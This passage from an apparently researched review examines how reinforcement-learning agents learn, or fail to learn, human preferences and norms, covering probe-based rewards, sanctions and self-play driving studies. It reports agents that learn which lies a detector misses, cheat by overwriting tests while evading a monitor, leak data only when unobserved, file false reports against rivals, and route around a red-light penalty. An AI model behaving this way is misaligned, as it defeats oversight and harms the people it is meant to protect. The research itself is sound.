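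*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, with mixed results. It trained a model to write programming puzzles that a second model would solve in one to three of eight attempts, a useful difficulty for learning. The probe used for the reward identified such puzzles with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of only 65%. Even so, training with this reward raised the share of useful puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%. Rewarding the model for the measured difficulty raised the share only to 14.0% and took more than twice as many solving attempts.

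However, about 74% of the trained model's puzzles were on a single topic, up from 32%. A frozen copy can't prevent this, because the model raises its score through what it writes, without tampering with the copy's activations. In a small test, Wolf and colleagues collected puzzles that the probe had wrongly rated as useful, trained another probe on them, and used it to constrain the reward. This kept most of the improvement without concentrating the puzzles on one topic. Of these studies, this test comes closest to the repeat step in Wichers's loop.

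Frozen activations gave much less protection when the training rewarded lies that the detector missed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe of the original model's activations to help label training data. A truthful answer was valued at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2. When the probe detected fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. A model trained with a probe that detected 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers.

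If the probe had missed lies at random, a lie would have earned an average reward of 2 − 3c, where c is the share of lies it caught. Lying would then have earned more than honesty only when c was below a third. The models lied even when c was much higher, so they had presumably learned which lies the probe would miss. Cundy and Gleave got more honest models by penalising departures from the original model more strongly. With realistic detectors, lying also stayed below 25% when the models learned from a fixed set of answers instead of trying out their own. The apple world resembles this experiment more than it resembles the previous two, because the agent gains apples whenever the classifier misses the person's anger.

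Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested a probe that read the live network. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalized it whenever the probe detected cheating. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs with a simple version of the probe still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors that made random errors did as well as the probe or better, even when their accuracy was similar or lower.

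The rewards in this experiment explain why random errors do less harm than errors the model can learn to exploit. Code earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the penalty for detected cheating cancelled the 3. If a monitor misses a random 10% of cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, less than the estimate by Wong and colleagues of about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the model can learn which cheats the monitor misses, cheating can earn nearly 3.5.

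The model first exploited errors that the probe already had, and the activations shifted only after cheating had become common. A frozen copy would therefore have addressed only the shift. The probe also had difficulty with unfamiliar states. In a second task, writing biographies, it detected 68% of the cheating in its training data but only about 30% of the kinds that emerged as the model trained.

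Wong and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on examples from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat. Penalising the answers that the probe flagged suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new runs, although the activations still shifted in the new runs. When they discarded the flagged answers instead, the activations did not shift, but some runs still ended in cheating.

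### Conditions for the loop to work

The most important condition is that people label new states in every round, chosen from those that the current agent visits and the classifier scores highly. Wichers does not specify this. In the earlier example, 50 random states would have only a 39% chance of including even one that the classifier gets wrong. After a round of training, the classifier would be wrong about almost all of the 50 states the agent visits most. A small number of labels might therefore be enough if people save most of them for later rounds.

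Each round should also be short, so that the agent stays near states the labels cover. The classifier should read a frozen copy of the network during the round, and the designers should replace the copy and refit the classifier afterwards. Refitting is difficult because the retrained network has learned to predict the old classifier's output, including its mistakes, so its activations may reflect those mistakes as well as the person's mood. If the agent has stopped angering the person, there will be few new angry moments to label, so the designers should keep the old examples.

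The classifier's scores have to vary enough for the agent to learn from them. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the improvement from training was more closely related to the variation in the probe's rewards than to the probe's accuracy. Where breaking the preference earns a high reward, the classifier also has to catch nearly all violations, including those that an agent would find only by searching for them. If the classifier only filters a finished agent's actions, its errors are much less likely to be exploited, because the agent no longer learns from its scores.

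Wichers did not train an agent using the preference classifier as a reward, and the follow-up project reported only how well its classifiers predicted. The studies of activation-based rewards all trained language models, and they used probes for falsehood, difficulty or cheating rather than for the preferences of someone the agent meets.

The experimenters could easily test this in the apple world, since they could compare the classifier's reward with the person's actual mood after every round. If the loop worked, the agent would use the fence less and the person would be angry less often. If it failed, the classifier's score would rise while the person stayed angry or kept away.

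## When knowing a preference changes behaviour: incentives and sanctions

Unless designers change the reward, as in Wichers's loop, an agent that has learned what somebody wants will act on it only when doing so earns more reward. Suppose an action brings the agent a gain g, but breaks a norm or goes against someone's wishes. With probability p this leads to a sanction that costs the agent c. Leaving discounting aside, the action is worth g − pc on average and holding back is worth 0, so the agent acts if

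g > p × c.

This rule does not include the harm h to the other person. An agent that also gave weight w to the harm itself would act only if g > pc + wh, but nothing in task-only training raises w above zero. If two people are equally likely to impose the same penalty c, the agent will treat them alike, however much more one suffers.

Learning about preferences can still change what the agent does, because it gives the agent a better estimate of p.

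### More knowledge, more violations

A better estimate of p can make the agent behave worse. In an invented example, g is 1 and c is 5, so the agent benefits from acting only when p is below 0.2. In half of situations p is 0.05, and in the other half it is 0.55, so it averages 0.3.

| What the agent knows | Chance of a sanction | Expected cost | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 0.30 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
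| That this is a low-risk situation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| That this is a high-risk situation | 0.55 | 2.75 | −1.75 |

An agent that cannot tell the situations apart always refrains. One that can tell them apart acts in the low-risk half, so it commits a violation in half of its opportunities. This raises its average reward from 0 to 0.375 and the average harm from 0 to h/2. Only one violation in 20 leads to a sanction, so the agent would seem almost harmless if judged by the number of complaints.

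With other numbers, knowledge reduces violations. If p is 0.05 in half the situations and 0.25 in the rest, the average is 0.15, and an agent that knows only the average always acts. A better-informed agent refrains in the second half. In general, learning more can only add violations if the agent used to refrain everywhere, and can only remove them if it used to act everywhere. In both examples, a probe for the chance of a sanction would work better on the informed agent, so a high AUC does not indicate whether the knowledge will reduce violations.

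The rule would work well for people if the expected sanction always equalled the harm (pc = h), because the agent would then act only when it gained more than the other person lost, just as if it cared about them. How closely real sanctions match the harm depends on who can impose them.

### Whose preferences the reward protects

A sanction affects the agent only if someone notices the action and responds, and the response reduces the agent's reward. If people notice half of all violations and respond to 40% of those, the probability p that a violation draws a response is 0.2. If any of the three conditions is never met, the expected sanction is zero.

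Task reward therefore protects people who can observe the agent, object to what it does and reduce its reward. It gives little protection to people who are absent, such as an owner who is away from home or someone not yet born, or to people who never find out, such as a customer whose private messages an agent has read. It gives none to people who see what is happening but have no power over the agent's reward, like the unhappy neighbour who lets the agent take the apples. A driving agent that yields only to avoid a collision fits this pattern, since a crash reduces its reward and a pedestrian's annoyance does not.

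Slow sanctions also protect people less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a sanction that arrives 500 steps after the violation has only 0.7% of its full weight, so a penalty of 5 counts as about 0.03.

The agent may also be able to reduce p, by waiting until nobody is looking or, in the apple world, by fencing the person off. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that this problem remains even when designers penalise violations directly. In their account, a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against the gains from breaking it, and training applies that penalty only when somebody notices a violation. Some drivers similarly slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it.

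They describe an email agent that negotiates a deal and must not disclose private messages. One version of the agent never discloses them, and another discloses them only when nobody would notice. When reviewers would catch a leak, neither version leaks and both earn the same reward. When reviewers would miss a leak and leaking is the only way to close the deal, the second version earns more, so training favours it. Even when detection is certain, a large enough gain from leaking can outweigh the penalty.

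The argument concerns what the reward favours, and does not rule out something like a firm constraint emerging inside a network. The second version of the agent must also be able to tell whether it is being watched. An agent that can't will behave the same either way, so the risk grows as agents get better at modelling the people around them.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an alternative in which the agent learns separate values for reward and for norm violations instead of adding them together. In one example, stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving at 70 km/h has one of 80, but both have a violation value of −1. Driving at 50 km/h has an expected reward of 60 and no violation. If the agent considers only actions without violations, it will drive at 50 km/h however large the rewards for stopping or speeding become. Baum and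 colleagues accept that this strict priority prevents a gain from outweighing the norm, but note that it still counts only the violations that someone noticed. The designers also have to supply the norm, so the agent no longer learns it implicitly.

### How far reputation and law extend the protection

One reply is that people rarely face an agent alone. They can refuse to deal with it again, warn others or go to court, and each of these raises p or c.

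Repeated dealings can raise c greatly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dealing with someone earns the agent 0.5 per step and the person breaks off for good after noticing a violation. The agent then loses 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 49.5 at 0.99. If the chance of detection is 0.05 and the gain is 1, c has to exceed 20 to deter the agent, so only the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is deterred. Reputation can deter the more short-sighted agent too. If ten other people hear about the violation and also break off, that agent loses eleven times 4.5, or 49.5.

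These losses also have to occur during training. If every episode ends before the person can refuse further dealings, or the next one starts with a stranger who has heard nothing about the agent's behaviour, the agent never experiences them. Increasing the loss c also has no effect when the probability of detection p is zero. At a detection rate of 1%, the loss has to be more than a hundred times the gain to deter the agent. Law can help absent and powerless people, because inspectors can look for violations and courts can act on a victim's behalf, but somebody still has to find the violation.

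Sanctions also have to fall on the right agents. If an agent faces a sanction with probability p₁ when it violates the norm and p₀ when it complies, the rule becomes

g > (p₁ − p₀) × c.

Punishing the innocent raises p₀ and so weakens deterrence. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) show how easily this can happen, using simulations in which language-model agents competed for attention on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished from a shared lake. Agents could report one another, and a single report removed the target and ended its rewards. Half the agents came from a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. In the social media and chatbot simulations, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate,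 probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

A better system tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best version removed half as many good agents while removing the same share of bad ones. Such reporting could protect social media users who never realise that a post misled them, since a competing agent can report it for them. But a selfish competitor will report a post only when it gains from doing so.

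A sanction may also have no effect on the agent's choices. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and went on committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, which it kept following, and in its reasoning it treated each report as more conflict. Courts and liability can still put pressure on the organisation that runs such an agent, and the organisation may respond by changing the agent's prompt or reward. In that case, the protection comes from the organisation, not from what the agent has learned about people.

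### Learning a taboo from punishment

In several experiments, agents learn norms because other agents punish violations. The best-known of these use rules with no obvious purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules" and prove that groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs, provided the rules themselves don't directly reduce payoffs. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether their group enforces its rules, so they can estimate p more accurately.

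Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether silly rules also help agents learn. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. Any agent can fire a beam that takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fires it.

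The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, so when an agent ate one, the other agents saw it change colour. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third condition added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each condition with a taboo and five in the condition without one.

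Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Eating it reduced their own reward, but the loss came too late for them to connect it with the berry. Under either taboo system they learned to avoid it, and the groups ended up with more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

The groups with the extra, pointless taboo did even better for a while. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, these groups earned more than those with one taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods. This is because agents have to learn to punish before anyone has a reason to comply. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Among the populations with one taboo, those that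 punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could have been due to chance.

The payoffs make this an easy norm to learn. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating a taboo berry and risks losing 35, so avoiding the berry scores higher on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 11%. Other berries are plentiful, so the real gain from breaking the taboo is usually smaller than 4.

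This setup also differs from the apple world, which has a person with a preference but no norm. The experiment's norm doesn't protect any victim's wishes, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The other agents punish because the environment rewards them for it.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

The programmers decided what was taboo in the berry experiment, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the norm emerged from the agents' own behaviour. These agents could "zap" one another. A first zap froze the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps deducted 10 points from its score and removed it for another 25 steps.

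Each agent had a classifier that predicted whether the group would punish what the agent was looking at. The classifier was trained on records of every zap and every missed opportunity to zap. The agent received a small extra reward for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not. The extra reward applied only to punishing others, so agents' only reason to comply was still to avoid being zapped.

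Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier and the extra reward. In one game, 16 agents could replant berry bushes in red, green or blue. Berries grew faster the more common their colour was, so everyone benefited from agreeing on one colour, but planting took time away from eating. Half the agents earned double for red berries, and the other half earned double for green. In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples would grow.

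The agents with classifiers were better at settling on one option in both games, and their groups earned more. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times, and on average the most common colour came to cover more than half the bushes. The agents zapped about as often as the comparison groups in that game and more often in the pollution game, which was run ten times, so the improvement came from whom they zapped.

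Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. When every berry is red, half the agents earn 2 per berry and the other half earn 1, while everyone earns 1 when every berry is blue. Once the group punished anyone who planted another colour, each agent did best by planting blue. These agents had learned and enforced a norm that went against their own preferences, much as a landlord might refuse an unmarried couple because other landlords seem to expect it.

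Further tests in the pollution game showed how much the results depended on the design. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than the comparison groups but worse than agents with access to the full public record. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a reason why the record matters: a sanction also informs everyone who sees or hears about it, whereas a penalty in standard reinforcement learning acts only on its target. In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after a fixed number of steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue, the groups' earnings rose early and then fell quickly.

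### Perfect enforcement is not enough

In both experiments, agents had hundreds of millions of steps in which to learn. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newcomers to groups that already had a norm. The agent enters a small simulated place, such as a café, and has to complete two goals in order, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents are scripted, and a hidden norm applies to everyone. The 50 norms are all arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see appears on it for one step. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm.

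Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, the kind of agent in the apple experiment, for a million steps on each norm. The agents earned 10 points for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Other agents trained without the collision and violation penalties. The table shows results in the café where the agents trained. Task success is the share of goals reached, and joint success requires reaching the goals with no violations.

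| Type of network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | collisions and violations | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| With image filters | none | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| With image filters | collisions and violations | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The agents trained without penalties could see the red crosses but had no reason to avoid them. They completed the task while almost always breaking the norm, as the decision rule predicts when c is zero. The penalties hardly raised joint success. With 150 test episodes per row, the increases of 1.3 and 4.0 points are each about one standard error or less.

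The penalties did change how the agents behaved. Agents trained with penalties waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time. At least three-quarters of the episodes in which they reached both goals were free of violations, compared with less than a tenth for the agents without penalties. They resemble the agent in the first example that knows only the average risk and so always refrains, because they had learned that acting was dangerous but mostly hadn't learned which actions were dangerous. Li and colleagues removed both penalties together, so some of the waiting may have been to avoid collisions. The researchers also trained only one agent of each type per norm.

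Here every violation brought an immediate sanction (p = 1), so weak enforcement can't explain the failure. The agents did best on norms about which places to enter, with joint success of 33% and 44% for the two kinds of network trained with penalties. They never succeeded on norms about queues or the timing and order of actions. In unfamiliar layouts, joint success over all norms was 2%.

Language-model agents did better, although Li and colleagues did not train them on these norms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint success, 55.3%, after 200 steps of watching and taking part. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0%, and 90.7% when told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken belief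 while other agents acted against it 173 times without penalty, and dropped it only after it was penalised itself.

A newcomer that has to break a norm to learn it will do some harm first, and it will learn nothing from people who can't sanction it. Reinforcement learning on related exercises helped only slightly. A small model that practised choosing permitted actions and judging others' actions went from 0% to 13.7% joint success on new norms, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

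### When the sanctions stop

None of these three studies switched the sanctions off and let the agents keep learning, so they don't show whether compliance would last. Köster and colleagues came closest by placing trained agents alone in a room with a single berry. The agents still avoided the taboo colours, including the harmless one, though nobody was there to punish them.

The agents' avoidance of the taboo berry while alone is weak evidence that the norm itself had become a motive. Their networks were frozen, so they would have kept their old habits anyway. During training, an agent that ate the berry unseen still changed colour, and others could punish it when they met it later. Avoiding the berry even when alone was therefore the best policy for an agent concerned only with points.

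The decline in Vinitsky and colleagues' groups when the classifiers kept learning may also be relevant. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. Once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifiers may have received no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved of, so the behaviour returned. Alternatively, agents may have kept zapping cooperators at random, and the classifiers learned to recommend doing so. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

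*Avalon-M1* (2026) compares behaviour with and without punishment more directly, testing a language model at several points during reinforcement learning on group rewards. In one test, agents chose how much of an endowment to put into a shared pool. Without punishment, they contributed 81% at step 100 of training but only 31% at step 150, and the figure only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. In a fishing test, however, agents kept close to a stated quota at every stage and never reported one another to an authority, though they could. They may have kept to the quota because they were told to, or because they could be reported.

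Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten agents that harvest a shared resource, can punish those who take more than the group's limit, and tend to copy whoever is doing best. The researchers switched off punishment at step 15, and cooperation faded because agents who took too much were no longer punished, so they did better and others copied them. These agents follow fixed rules and do not learn by reinforcement, but the simulation shows how a group can lose a norm that only punishment had made worthwhile.

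*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far a motive is intrinsic by how little compliance depends on external reward. To test this in a trained agent, an experimenter would have to remove the sanctions and wait long enough for the agent to learn that they had stopped. Consider a hypothetical Q-learning agent that gets a reward of 4 for eating a taboo berry and, half the time, a sanction of 35. Ignoring later rewards, it values eating the berry at 4 − 17.5 = −13.5, against 0 for walking past. If the sanctions stop, and each time the agent eats the berry its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new value of 4, then after n tries the estimate is 4 − 17.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which first becomes positive at the fifteenth. But the agent now eats the berry only when it explores at random, and if that happens once in 100 encounters, it will go on avoiding the berry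 for about 1,500 encounters. An experimenter who stopped after 500 would see the agent comply almost every time and might conclude that it was intrinsically motivated to follow the norm, even though it was avoiding the berry only because its estimate still reflected the old sanctions.

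## Which traffic and walking norms agents pick up in simulation

An agent that loses reward in crashes has a reason to follow some traffic norms even if nobody punishes it for breaking them. For example, it has a reason not to pull out in front of another car, because it may crash. But it has this reason only where following the norm makes a crash less likely. Many traffic norms are choices between arrangements that would be equally safe, such as driving on the left or on the right.

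### Which side to pass on

Two people walking towards each other avoid a collision if both keep right or both keep left. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walkers that faced this choice. An agent received a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding, and discounting made the reward worth more the sooner the agent arrived. It could see the other agents' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their goals or preferred speeds.

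The agents developed conventions, although the reward had no term for them. When two identical agents had to swap places, they passed each other on the right, even if one started slightly to the side. But two agents that differed in size and speed passed on the left, a distinction that human conventions don't make. Chen and colleagues report that the behaviour depended largely on the network's initial weights and on the random situations it met in training.

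In North America, people tend to pass on the right and overtake on the left. Chen and colleagues trained a network with up to four agents at a time, and it usually passed on the right but also tended to overtake on the right. They then trained two more copies, adding a small penalty to one for breaking the North American, right-handed rules and to the other for breaking the mirror-image, left-handed rules. The table shows how often pairs of agents followed the right-handed rules.

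| Extra penalty | Passing | Crossing paths | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| For breaking right-handed rules | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| For breaking left-handed rules | 2% | 15% | 14% |

If a separate coin toss settled the convention for each of the three situations, an agent would match all three human conventions one time in eight. Training with copies of itself would not correct a mismatch, because the copies share its conventions.

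A small penalty is enough to teach agents which side to pass on because both sides are otherwise almost equally good. To teach passing on the right, Chen and colleagues penalised an agent whenever an oncoming agent was a short distance ahead and to its right. They did not have to define this region precisely, since shrinking the penalised regions by 30% slowed training but had little effect on what the agents learned. Following either set of rules raised the average delay in reaching the goal from 0.27 seconds to about 0.3.

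Some agents still kept to the wrong side after 2,000 training episodes unless Chen and colleagues added mirror images of the agents' paths to the training data. They attribute this to how rarely random exploration finds a whole alternative route. An agent that tries the other side alone will also meet partners that still follow the old convention.

Chen and colleagues ran the right-handed version on a robot moving at walking speed through a busy university building. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene in ten trips. They did not run comparison trips with the version that lacked the extra penalty, so the results don't show how much the norm contributed.

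### Driving in a simulated Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested a wider range of norms on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They trained the agents by self-play, meaning that the other drivers were copies of the learner, and used no human driving data. The training was not purely task-only, because several terms of the reward encoded traffic norms. An agent

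- gained 0.25 for reaching each waypoint on its route;
- lost reward for hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road, and more at higher speeds;
- lost reward for crossing the stop line of a red light;
- lost reward for accelerating, braking or cornering hard;
- gained a little for staying near the centre of its lane;
- gained a little for pointing along the lane, and lost reward for facing the wrong way;
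- gained a little for moving forwards at 2.5 metres per second or more.

The weights of most reward terms varied at random between agents, which produced both careful and reckless drivers. In tests, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their strictest values. The reward had no term for giving way to other cars or pedestrians, so agents would have had to learn any such norm from the other terms.

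The first test was whether the agent turned from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios it started in the wrong lane before a turn, and it changed lanes in time in all but one. It usually changed lanes almost at once for right turns, but only one to three seconds before left turns. The agent may not have learned this norm from experience alone, because its waypoints came from a map of legal connections between lanes and could guide it into the correct lane.

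### Who gives way at a stop line

Sisask and colleagues next tested priority, using 63 scenarios in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout and would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on the main road and the other was on a side road with a stop line. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated every stop line as a requirement to give way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in only 41%. With 63 scenarios, 41% is within one and a half standard errors of 50%, so priority may have had no influence on which car gave way.

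An example with invented rewards shows why training might produce this. Each cell gives the main-road car's reward first.

| | Side-road car waits | Side-road car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | 1.0 and 0.9 | −2 and −2 |
| Main-road car waits | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 1.0 |

The agents have to avoid both going at once, and preferably avoid both waiting. Their rewards add up to 1.9 whichever car goes first. In self-play, an agent is sometimes on the main road and sometimes on the side road. If it takes both roles equally often, it averages 0.95 under the legal rule, the opposite rule, or a rule that whoever is closer goes first, so training doesn't favour the legal rule.

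Even if the side-road car had always waited, it might have done so because it was slower or farther away, rather than because of the stop line. To test whether the line mattered, Sisask and colleagues repeated the scenarios with the lines hidden from the agents and everything else unchanged. This is like the activation edits described earlier, except that it changes the agent's input. An agent that used the line would give way less often when the line was hidden.

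Hiding the line changed which car gave way in only one of the 63 scenarios, and in that one the side-road car gave way only after the line was hidden. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the tests provide no evidence that the agent uses the line. The comparison tests only the marking, so the agents could still have recognised a side road by its shape. But if they were using another cue to which car had priority, the side-road car should have given way much more often than 41% of the time.

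An older study had more encouraging results. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020), agents learned to drive quickly to their destinations without colliding. Seven social driving behaviours emerged, including obeying traffic signals and following lanes. Noisy perception and a high density of agents were crucial to this result.

The stop lines may have had no effect in Tartu because the agents had noise-free information about the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Drivers who know exactly when another car will arrive can work out each encounter as it happens, so they gain less from a fixed rule that both sides know than drivers with poor information do. Sisask and colleagues already plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to make the simulation more realistic, and could repeat the stop-line test under those conditions.

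### Pedestrians who wait and pedestrians who walk

In another 64 scenarios, a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, and the car stopped in 39% of them. Sisask and colleagues then had the pedestrian cross.

| What the car did when the pedestrian was walking | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

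Sisask and colleagues count the first two rows as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. The pedestrian presumably wants to cross in both sets of scenarios, but only a walking pedestrian is about to be in the car's way. Even when the pedestrian was walking, the car mostly took the route that lost the least time. It stopped less often for pedestrians who were crossing than for those who were waiting.

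The training gave the agent little reason to learn what pedestrians want. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they never hesitated, stepped back or gave up because of a car. The agent also saw only an object's size and motion, not whether it was a person or a vehicle. When it stopped for a waiting pedestrian, it may have been allowing for a small object that might start to move.

### A gap in the red-light penalty

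Sisask and colleagues also tested their agents in CARLA, a driving simulator with standard test routes. They reviewed 110 of the red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in definitions. In these cases, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line but before it had fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training had not penalised.

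The other 16% were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulation, a red light's stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The agent learned to avoid the penalty for crossing on red by driving round the line in the oncoming lane, then returning to its own side.

Under the published formulas, going around the red line through the oncoming lane drew a smaller penalty than crossing it. At the strictest settings, the penalty for crossing the line was 1. The penalty for facing the wrong way was about 0.025 per step of a tenth of a second, so two seconds in the oncoming lane added up to about 0.5 if no other car was coming. This loophole exists only because the red-light penalty depended on touching a line, so Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

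The agent also failed to stop at many stop signs in CARLA. In 62% of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, there was no other car that it had to respond to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign instead of at it. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Drivers must stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty, but an agent that isn't penalized for ignoring the sign only loses time by stopping there.

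### Why Gigaflow broke fewer rules

The Tartu study was modelled on Gigaflow, a much larger system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gigaflow's agents also learned without human driving data. When set to prioritise safety, they drove an average of over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as incidents, so running a red light did not.

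The table compares the two systems in CARLA, using whichever of the two Tartu networks had the lower collision rate. Each cell gives events per kilometre, first for the Tartu agent and then for Gigaflow.

| Set of routes | Collisions with vehicles | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 0.02 and 0.07 | 2.20 and 0.01 | 0.73 and 0.00 |
| LAV | 0.04 and 0.00 | 3.66 and 0.00 | 2.13 and 0.00 |
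| Longest6 | 0.10 and 0.08 | 2.82 and 0.04 | 0.64 and 0.03 |

The two systems avoided other vehicles about equally well, but the Tartu agent broke far more rules. The difference in definitions explains only part of this. If 16% of its red-light violations on each set of routes were reward hacking, those violations alone would give rates of 0.35, 0.59 and 0.45, still far above Gigaflow's.

Together with the tests at stop lines and crosswalks, this suggests that agents learn what prevents collisions more reliably than they learn who has priority. The earlier decision rule, that an agent breaks a norm when the gain exceeds the expected loss, predicts the same pattern, because a crash reduces the agent's reward regardless of who had the right of way.

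Gigaflow shows that self-play agents can follow more of the rules than Tartu's did, but the penalties look too similar to explain the gap in red-light violations. Both systems penalised crossing a stop line on red by up to 1. At 10 metres per second and the strictest settings, a Gigaflow agent lost about 0.55 for two seconds in the oncoming lane, almost the same as in Tartu. The penalty for a crash at that speed was 4 in Gigaflow and 2 in Tartu, so Gigaflow agents had more reason to avoid the oncoming lane, but this would matter only when other cars were near. Sisask and colleagues were surprised that Gigaflow had so few red-light violations with such a similar reward.

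Both teams also kept red lights short. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited them to 10 seconds because a discounted reward makes agents impatient. Suppose an agent expects future rewards worth 3 once it passes the light. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, waiting 10 seconds reduces their value by about 0.1, but waiting two minutes reduces it by about 1, as much as the largest penalty for crossing on red. Careful agents therefore had no reason to learn to run the short lights. They then waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks, though the reward might not have taught them to do so if they had trained with long lights.

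For stop signs, the reward could explain the whole difference, but the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent. According to its main text, agents lost reward for running stop signs, while its appendix mentions only red lights. If the main text is right, the designers taught the agents this norm. Otherwise, the agents either picked it up without a penalty or benefited from how the researchers translated CARLA's signs into the agents' inputs.

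Gigaflow also trained on much more driving (the equivalent of 9,500 years, compared with 57 for the Tartu agent in the table), and its networks had about ten times as many parameters. Some skills, such as merging traffic from several closed roads, became reliable only late in its training. The other Tartu network, which trained on 630 years of driving, also had fewer red-light violations, but it had a different design and completed much less of its routes. It is not clear why more practice would stop an agent from driving round a stop line, since more practice also gives the agent more chances to discover that this works.

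The training maps may explain more, because Gigaflow trained on altered copies of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu agents trained on nothing similar. On Waymax, a benchmark whose maps were new to both, Gigaflow still collided less often (in 0.43% of scenarios, against 2.20%), so familiar maps don't fully explain its greater skill. But of the three benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, only CARLA penalises running a red light, so we don't know whether Gigaflow would obey the lights equally well on unfamiliar maps.

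No experiment separates these explanations. Sisask and colleagues could train their agent on CARLA's maps, once with the original stop lines and once with lines that extend across the whole road. If the violations disappeared only with the longer lines, the gap in the penalty would be the cause. If they also disappeared with the original lines, familiarity with the maps would be the better explanation.

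### Turning a norm up or down

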